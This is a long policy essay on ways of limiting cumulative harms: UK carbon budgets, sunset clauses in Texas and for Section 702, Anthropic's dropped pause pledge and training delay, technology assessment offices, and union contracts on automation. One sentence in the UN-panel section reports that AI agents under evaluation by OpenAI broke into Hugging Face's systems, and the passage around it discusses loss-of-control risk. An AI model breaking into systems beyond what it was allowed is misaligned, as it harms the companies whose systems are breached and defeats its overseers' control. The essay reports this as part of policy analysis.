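Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. It required the UK to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to a 100 percent cut in net emissions, which are emissions minus what forests and other sinks absorb. For the years before 2050, Parliament sets carbon budgets that cap total emissions over each five-year period, so extra emissions in a cold winter can be offset by lower emissions in another year.

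Ministers must set each carbon budget by June 30 of the twelfth year before it begins. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level and reports on progress every year. If ministers choose a different level, they have to explain why. They can alter a budget later only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must first take the committee's advice and win a vote in Parliament.

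The long lead time gives companies notice, but it also fits Seip's remark, because most of the ministers who set a budget will have left office before anyone has to meet it.

The penalties for exceeding a carbon budget are weak. The minister must explain the failure to Parliament and propose cuts to make up for it, but nobody pays a fine. Campaigners can go to court, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. Both times the government had to write a better plan, but the judges did not order it to cut emissions by any particular amount.

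The UK has met all three completed budgets, which the government measures in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases:

| Period | Budget | Emissions counted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

This record is less impressive than it looks. The financial crisis cut emissions soon after Parliament set the first budgets, and the pandemic cut them again in 2020. Until the end of that year, the accounts also used the UK's share of the EU emissions cap in place of actual emissions from power stations and large factories, so changes to that share helped create the surplus. The Act allows ministers to carry a surplus forward, but the Climate Change Committee advised them not to after both the second and third budgets, because policy had done little to produce it.

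Still, the UK's annual emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level. The budgets leave out emissions from making imported goods, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the seventh budget reports that these have stayed roughly flat since about 2008, so the UK does not seem to have cut emissions just by moving production abroad. Most of the cuts came from the power sector, as the country stopped burning coal. It is hard to know how much of the fall the Act caused, since carbon prices and European pollution rules also helped to close the coal plants.

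The next budgets are much tighter: 1,950 million tonnes for 2023–27, 1,725 million for 2028–32 and 965 million for 2033–37. On June 2, 2026, the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed 535 million tonnes for 2038–42, about 87 percent below 1990 levels. This averages 107 million tonnes a year and includes the UK's share of international aviation and shipping, which the first three budgets left out. The House of Commons approved the proposal by 332 votes to 94 on June 24, six days before the legal deadline, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026).

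The government has yet to show how it will pay for the carbon cuts. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* notes that a delivery plan was still to come, and that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had just cut the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence.

The bigger threat is repeal. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election, arguing that its targets made energy expensive. Reform UK, which led the national polls for much of that year, also wants to abandon net zero. A UK Parliament cannot bind its successors, so either party would need only an ordinary majority. The Act can't prevent repeal, but because of it a government has to abandon the limit openly, in a recorded vote. Without the Act, a government could let the target slip a little each year without saying so.

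### Sunset clauses in theory and in Texas

A sunset clause changes what happens when legislators do nothing. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators want to keep a law, 45 want to end it, and ten will not spend time on it. A permanent law stays, because its opponents cannot get 51 votes to repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause ends, because its supporters cannot get 51 votes to renew it. With 60 supporters the law survives either way, though if it has a sunset clause they have to vote for it again.

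The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators often act in a hurry and know little about a new problem. If a law expires, they have to decide again after seeing how it works, and a mistake does less harm because it does not last by default. This suits an aggregate that grows gradually, since legislators have to look at how large it has become each time the law expires.

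Legislatures may renew laws with sunset clauses without reviewing them. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. The Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, set expiry dates for 16 of its provisions, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Texas has applied sunset clauses more systematically. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies come up for renewal, usually every 12 years. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mainly of legislators, first reviews each agency and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. The commission has conducted 603 reviews, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. As a result, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved their functions elsewhere or merged them.

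About 7 percent of reviews ended in outright abolition, or 16 percent including transfers and mergers. Outright abolitions have also slowed. An older count by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, with financial figures up to 2013, listed 37, so there have been only five since.

Reviews can be useful even if they rarely abolish an agency. Most states need a transport department, so the useful question is whether it should change. The Texas commission says that the legislature has adopted about 80 percent of its recommendations, and that the state has saved or gained $17 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985. Those are its own estimates, and it has a reason to make them generous. But Texas appears to get real changes from agencies it was always going to renew, probably because trained staff study each one before the vote.

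The deadline also gives leverage to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2009 the bill to renew the transport department failed, and legislators had to hold a short special session to keep it going, according to the Texas Comptroller. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but in 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the renewal of the state medical board and several other agencies to force a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use.

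### Section 702 and the votes of 2026

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. They also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results. Each search may be easy to justify, but together the searches can amount to a large system for looking through Americans' messages.

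Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The renewals were not entirely automatic. In 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on whether the FBI should generally need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, so the proposal failed. Congress did tighten the FBI's rules, and it renewed the law for two years instead of the previous six. Without an expiry date, the warrant requirement might never have reached a vote.

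The two years ran out in April 2026, and after a late-night standoff Congress extended the law by ten days. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the holdouts wanted at least a warrant requirement for the FBI. The law was still in force in June, when the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). That put Section 702 on course to lapse for the first time. Congress was also fighting over who should run the intelligence agencies, as DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

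Even a lapse would not have stopped the surveillance immediately. A federal court approves the collection each year, and the law lets it continue until the current approval runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Some legislators still feared that companies would challenge the orders they received in court and stop handing over messages in the meantime.

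The grace period is sensible, since the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. But it also removes much of the pressure to decide. The sunset clause was meant to force a fresh decision on the whole programme, but April's deadline instead produced ten more days of negotiation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An AI company that promises to stop at a certain point is trying to bind itself more literally than a parliament does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones.

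Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its training or release.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, describe two reasons, the first of which was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors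 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy encouraged self-deception. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

Anthropic's new policy keeps existing safeguards but turns many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

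Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but critics in the comments felt misled. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written openly about escape clauses.

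A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's old policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The critics are mostly right by Elster's definition. Anthropic could undo the commitment it had made, and the only external constraint was the damage to its reputation. That constraint had some force, but evidently not enough. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

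Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. But they warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself.

### The six-week delay

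Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

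Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then start a better training run.

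The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will automate AI research. But a simpler calculation also suggests that one company can do little alone. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability in 50 weeks and its closest rival in 52. If the leader stops all its work for six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only two weeks later than it would have. If both stop for six weeks, it arrives six weeks later. A company acting alone can delay the capability by no more than its lead over its closest rival, and it gives up that lead by doing so.

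This supports Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge in February. Using rough numbers, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent when a competitor does, then Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every company can believe that things will go better if it builds the technology first. Amodei says a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

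Outsiders also had trouble telling how much Anthropic had given up. Another commenter asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors therefore do not seem to have expected a large cost, though other news may have moved the price. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

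Anthropic's second, more systematic promise is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was less critical because the wait would apply to one model after another. He estimates that if the waits continued as AI took over more of the research, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

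Amodei wants a law that would make every leading US company wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the shorter wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

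## Advising parliaments on technology as a whole: the US Office of Technology Assessment and its European counterparts

A waiting period or an expiry date gives legislators time to look at a total, but somebody still has to study it. Since the 1970s, several parliaments have funded technology assessment offices to do this for new technologies.

A regulator usually judges one product at a time. An official who tests a new car can check the brakes but has no reason to ask what will happen to the local railway once most families own a car. A technology assessor would ask that question. Unlike the staff who write a programmatic review, the assessor does not need a list of proposed projects. The assessor reports to legislators, who can change the law.

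### How the US office worked

The idea for the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut congressman who worried about pollution and other side effects of new technology and wanted an office that would warn Congress about them early. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress agreed mainly because its members depended on the president's agencies for technical advice and wanted their own source of it.

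Opponents feared an "Office of Technology Harassment", according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, and the management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco. The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even past ones. He thought Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. Daddario replied that the office would supply information but not regulate anything.

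The Technology Assessment Act passed the House by 256 votes to 118 and became law in October 1972. It put the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. OTA's staff checked whether the subject had broad support in both parties, and the board decided whether to go ahead, according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Staff and contractors then gathered evidence with help from a panel of experts and interested groups, and outsiders reviewed the draft.

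The reports generally compared options without recommending one. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that the office came to see this as a mistake. By 1995 OTA had published nearly 750 reports and papers. At that time it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

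OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects that Congress would need to understand in future. The committee chairs on the board thought this would take staff away from the studies they wanted, and Peterson left after about a year. From then on the office mostly answered questions that committees had already thought to ask. This seriously limited its ability to address small decisions, because their combined effect can grow for years before any committee notices it.

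### From a surveillance study to a law

A judge who approves a wiretap considers one suspect and one telephone line. In the early 1980s two congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to look at electronic surveillance across the whole federal government, which led to its report *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985).

OTA sent questions to all the main parts of the government except the intelligence agencies. Of the 142 units that replied, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance, including six that monitored email or planned to. The respondents also reported 85 computerized record systems used for law enforcement, investigations or intelligence, which held about 288 million records on 114 million people. None of the operators supplied the figures OTA had requested on how accurate and complete the records were.

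Someone could intercept an email at five stages, from the sender's terminal to the email company's files, and OTA found that the law offered little or no protection at most of them. OTA wrote that Congress could do nothing or could protect email as strongly as first-class letters. It said Congress could also bring video surveillance under the wiretap law and set up a board to oversee the government's use of databases for surveillance.

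A year later Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended the wiretap law to email and set rules for access to stored messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) quotes OTA's conclusion that existing protections for email were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent".

But the committee traces the law to a question that Senator Patrick Leahy put to the Justice Department in 1984, and the first bills appeared a month before OTA's report, so OTA did not start the process. The study probably still helped. One sponsor, Representative Robert Kastenmeier, chaired a subcommittee that had requested it, so he may have known the findings early.

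Congress acted on the interception of individual messages but did much less about the total. It never created the independent board. A 1988 law required federal agencies that match records between databases to set up review boards, but each agency appoints its own.

### Missile defence and the price of neutrality

In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, on whether President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would work. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on.

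The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information. OTA's director chose three experts to review the paper, and they commended it. The office then published two longer assessments, in 1985 and 1988, which were also critical. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

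Kunkle reports that the charge of exposing secrets did not hold up, but that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. According to the political scientist Bruce Bimber, an office in OTA's position had reason to avoid controversy because it served dozens of committees, run by politicians from both parties and both chambers, any of whom might turn against it. A president's adviser, by contrast, serves one person, who may reward loyalty. Staying neutral was OTA's safest course, especially after early accusations that it worked for Senator Edward Kennedy.

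Neutrality also meant that few people would lose much if the office closed. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress. OTA took less than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on its own operations. In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) concludes that Republicans chose OTA because it was small and little known and had no constituency to defend it. They could say they had abolished a whole agency without offending a powerful group.

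Blair gives a similar account and doubts that missile defence was decisive. OTA's main clients were committee leaders, many of whom had just lost their positions. New members did not know what the office did. The House narrowly approved a plan to move a smaller version of the office into the Library of Congress, as Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*, but the final law dropped the plan. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

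Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. This seems doubtful, since the party most likely to support it had just lost its majority. A better defence would have been to make OTA useful to ordinary members as well as committee chairs, as Blair would now do.

It is hard to measure what Congress lost. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, examined 755,540 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. According to Mclaren's summary, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, committees that had relied on OTA have not since managed to invite the same level of experts from research organizations. The office therefore seems to have helped committees find expert witnesses, but this doesn't show whether they wrote better laws as a result.

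Blair's best examples are technical. In the late 1980s, before Congress capped sulphur dioxide, OTA staff modelled how particular changes to the Clean Air Act would affect individual states. An earlier study had found that the electricity industry could cope with more competition if Congress introduced it carefully, and Congress later did so. But Blair helped to run the office, and The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, written as it closed, says that its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact.

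### The European offices

By 1995 several European parliaments had copied or adapted OTA, and they made different choices about who should do the work.

| Office | Set up | Who does the work | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | An independent institute paid by the education ministry | Studies and public debates |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | A public body until 2012 | Citizen panels |
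| STOA, European Parliament | 1987 | Outside researchers, chosen under a panel of members | Commissioned studies |
| POST, United Kingdom | 1989 | Parliamentary staff, under a board of members and scientists | Four-page briefings |
| TAB, Germany | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract to parliament | Long reports |

POST began as a charity because the government would not pay for it, and Parliament took over its funding in 1993. Its four-page briefings avoid one common complaint about OTA, that its reports were too slow and too long for busy politicians, but they mostly summarize existing research.

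TAB can study subjects in more depth. Members from each party in the German parliament normally choose its subjects by consensus, so one party cannot easily use it against another. Its best-known study, from 2011, examined what would happen if a large part of Germany lost electricity for two weeks. A hospital, a waterworks and a telephone company can each have a sensible emergency plan that relies on diesel deliveries. If they all need diesel at once and the filling station pumps have no power, the plans fail together, which an inspector of a single hospital would not have found. Civil protection planners have used the study, although it is hard to tell which later measures they would have taken anyway.

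STOA had its clearest effect almost by accident. In 1998 it presented a paper on technologies of political control by the British researcher Steve Wright, who wrote in a few of its pages that the US National Security Agency routinely intercepted telephone calls, faxes and emails across Europe. The press took up the story, and the European Parliament set up a special committee, which concluded in 2001 that an interception system known as Echelon existed. On September 5 of that year, the Parliament recommended that people encrypt their messages and that governments agree on stronger protections, but it had no authority over the intelligence agencies. After the attacks on New York and Washington six days later, governments soon wanted more surveillance.

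### Consensus conferences in Denmark

The Danish Board of Technology came closer to Kahn's voting test by asking ordinary people about the total directly. From 1987 it ran consensus conferences, each made up of about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject.

The citizens spent two weekends learning about a technology and deciding what to ask. They helped choose the experts, questioned them in public over several days, and wrote a report with recommendations, which the board gave to parliament. OTA had left recommendations to Congress, but a panel of citizens could give an opinion without seeming to take a party's side.

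In 1996 the American writer Richard Sclove credited these conferences with influencing several decisions. After the first one, parliament left genetically modified animals out of its initial biotechnology research programme. Later conferences influenced limits on the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers, and a ban on irradiating food other than dry spices. However, Sclove campaigned for more public participation, and Denmark was already cautious, having passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, a year before the first conference.

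Fifteen volunteers cannot represent a whole country, and the organizers influence the result by choosing the background reading. The pressure to agree may also hide real differences. Still, the method addresses a weakness in Kahn's test, where people asked to vote on a large question may know very little about it.

The board was more visible to the public than OTA, but a small advisory body is easy to cut from a budget even when people know about it. The government's budget for 2012 ended the board's grant, parliament repealed the law it operated under, and it continued as a private foundation that had to find its own money.

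### The Collingridge dilemma

All these offices face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose the 1,000 households in the stove example are about to install a new kind of stove. A clean burner adds $50 to the price of each stove, but replacing an ordinary burner later costs $400. There is a 20 percent chance that the smoke will turn out harmful enough to make the town replace the burners.

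If the town requires clean burners now, the cost is $50,000. If it waits, it will pay either nothing or $400,000, with an expected cost of $80,000. A $5,000 study that settled the question in advance would cut the expected cost to $15,000, because the town would pay for clean burners only if it needed them. But if half the households installed stoves before the study appeared, the expected cost would rise to $50,000, the same as requiring clean burners from the start without a study.

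Advice can therefore be accurate and still come too late to be worth its cost. OTA's full reports could take 18 months or more. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports an estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task complexity would grow 6- to 23-fold during an 18-month assessment.

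Collingridge advised governments to favour technologies that they could change or abandon cheaply, so that a mistake would do less damage. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and his advice is useful even if, as Ruff thought, nobody can predict a technology's effects.

### Advice on AI since OTA

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million on this, but the final budget included no money for it. Congress has instead relied on its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which produced its first technology assessment in 2002. It had published only 16 by April 2020, fewer than one a year. In 2019 GAO created a larger science and technology team, with plans to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Blair thinks GAO is good at auditing programmes but has not matched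 OTA's peer review or access to experts.

GAO's April 2025 assessment of generative AI shows how the Collingridge dilemma can persist after a technology is in wide use. GAO found that training and running these systems can take large amounts of electricity and water, but companies generally do not report the details, so it could not give a reliable total. Its policy options included improving data collection and reporting, and leaving things as they were. In Britain, POST published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025, one on its possible uses and one on ethics and regulation.

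In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a body with a much wider remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts advise all governments, but under the founding resolution they may not prescribe policies. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers subjects from economics to child safety and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also restates Collingridge's problem, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

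The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, which should get its advice out faster. The first appeared in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones.

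Like OTA, the panel has already faced the objection that neutrality can hide a political choice. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. This criticism of the definition is fair, although Salvaggio notes that the panel's report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

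### Making somebody answer the advice

Advice has the best chance of changing a decision when legislators lack facts and have not yet taken sides. Legislators were roughly in that position on email in 1985. But the president had already committed himself to missile defence, and a finding that the shield would not work mainly made enemies.

The influence of advice also depends on whether anyone must respond to it and when it arrives. Britain's Climate Change Committee has no more power to decide than OTA had, but ministers who reject its advice on a carbon budget must explain why. Nobody in Congress had to reply to an OTA report, and no government has to reply to the UN panel. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports just before legislators have to vote on an agency's future.

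A legislature could add such a duty without giving the assessors any power over policy. For example, it could require AI companies to report their electricity and water use, have GAO publish the total each year, and oblige a minister or committee to respond within 90 days if the total passed a set level. The minister or committee could decide to do nothing, but would have to say so publicly and give reasons.

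## Bargaining over automation for a whole industry: Hollywood, the docks and hospitals

Unions and employers can limit a technology without waiting for a legislature to act. Employers usually choose automation one crane, one film role or one hospital department at a time. In an industry-wide contract, the two sides agree in advance how employers will make all those choices.

### Why one actor or studio cannot hold back alone

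Suppose a studio offers each of 100 background actors $500 for a body scan that it can use to fill crowd scenes. Each scan replaces ten days of acting at $200 a day. The actors can earn $80 a day doing something else, so each scan costs the group $1,200, or $12 per actor.

An actor who accepts therefore gains $500 and loses $12. If all 100 accept, each gains $500 and loses $1,200. An actor who turns down the scan while the other 99 accept is even worse off, losing $1,188 without getting the $500.

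A union can bargain for all 100 actors at once. Each scan saves the studio $2,000 in wages, so any price per scan between $1,200 and $2,000 leaves both sides better off. At $1,600, each actor gains $400 and the studio saves $400 a scan. An industry-wide contract can therefore permit automation and give actors a share of the savings.

Studios have a similar problem. A studio that keeps paying actors while its rivals use scans has higher costs and may lose its investors. If all the studios sign the same contract, none falls behind by keeping to it. This is one reason film studios and port operators bargain through associations.

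### The 1960 agreement on the west coast docks

Longshoremen on the Pacific coast, who load and unload ships, had won rules about how much a sling could carry, how many men made up a gang and how often they had to handle the same cargo. These rules protected jobs but slowed the work. By the late 1950s, the leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) doubted that they could hold off machines for much longer. They decided to give up the rules in exchange for payment while employers were still willing to offer it.

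The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods and use labour-saving machines. In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement. It also guaranteed longshoremen a minimum weekly income if the new methods cut their hours, but not if the cause was slow trade.

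The guarantee covered only men already fully registered, so the number it protected would shrink as they retired. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would fall in proportion. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, says that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund came to about 15 percent of that. Longshoremen also received higher wages and better pensions, but in hindsight the union seems to have given up its work rules for less than they were worth.

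Shipping containers then changed the work much more than bigger slings had. Longshoremen had handled crates and sacks individually, but anyone could pack a container at a warehouse miles inland, and members of another union, the Teamsters, often did. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) reports that about 15,000 longshoremen went on strike in 1971 and closed the ports for a total of 134 days. One of their opening demands was to abolish the 1960 fund.

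The new contract guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and men with a lower registration 18 hours' pay. Employers also had to pay $1 a ton for containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the charge illegal. The longshoremen had lost work that moved inland, and the law stopped their union from pursuing it there.

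West coast employers still have the right they bought in 1960 to use labour-saving devices. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers, says the current contract bars the union from interfering with such devices.

### The 2025 contract on the east coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, has fought automation much harder. According to Fortune (2024), its previous contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing. The union therefore had a veto. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days. They went back after winning a 62 percent pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January, according to Fortune (2025).

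The result is in USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance. Until September 2030, employers may not build fully automated terminals or use container equipment "devoid of human interaction". They also may not use remote-controlled cranes to load and unload ships. For most other new technology, they must follow a fixed procedure:

1. The employer notifies the union, and the two sides at that port have 120 days to agree on staffing and training.
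2. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from the union and the employers has 30 days to settle the matter.
3. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and both sides have to accept the ruling.

An employer that breaks these rules can owe $10,000 a day to a fund for local dockworkers. The union has kept full automation out, but an arbitrator can now approve a semi-automated crane over the union's objection.

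| | West coast, 1960 | East coast, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What employers may automate | Almost anything, if it is safe and does not overwork people | Nothing fully; other technology after talks or arbitration |
| During a dispute over staffing | The employer goes ahead with its own plan | The employer waits |
| Protection for workers | A fund and an income guarantee | Staffing agreed port by port, with at least one operator per yard crane at busy times |
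| End date | July 1966 | September 2030 |

The rule about what happens during a dispute may matter as much as the other terms. In 1960 the machine was already running while the two sides argued, so delay hurt the union. On the east coast today delay hurts the employer, which gives the union more bargaining power even if it expects to lose the arbitration.

East coast employers also pay several charges on each ton of cargo in containers that ILA members did not pack. The charges, the first of which dates from 1960, help fund dockworkers' pay and health care. The union thus still receives a share of the savings from containers, which transformed its members' work more than 60 years ago.

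ILA members approved the contract with nearly 99 percent in favour, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). The contract bans full automation but does not limit the number of semi-automated cranes along the coast. Each port negotiates separately, so dockworkers could lose many jobs through a series of local agreements that each seem reasonable.

### The writers' contracts of 2023 and 2026

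The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Writers feared that a studio would generate a rough script and then pay one of them a lower rate to rewrite it.

Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio cannot credit AI as a writer or use an AI-generated draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. It must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. It cannot require writers to use AI, and they need the studio's consent to use it. These rules remove much of the money that writers feared studios would save by using AI, though they do not limit how much text a studio may generate.

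The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps these protections. It also requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, according to the WGA's summary, but it has no right to a payment.

AI competed with other demands in the talks. The guild's health fund was running short, and a main result was a projected $280 million in new company contributions to it. A union can win only so much in one round of bargaining, and writers who need health insurance now may reasonably put it ahead of a share in future AI licences. Guild members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026).

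### Actors and "significant additional value"

The contract between the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the studios covers two kinds of artificial performer. A digital replica is a copy of a real actor, who generally has to consent and be paid. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not recognizable as anyone in particular and is not voiced by a human.

Since 2023, producers have had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic. In the 2026 contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, producers also declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the producer must show this value compared with both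 a digital replica and a live actor.

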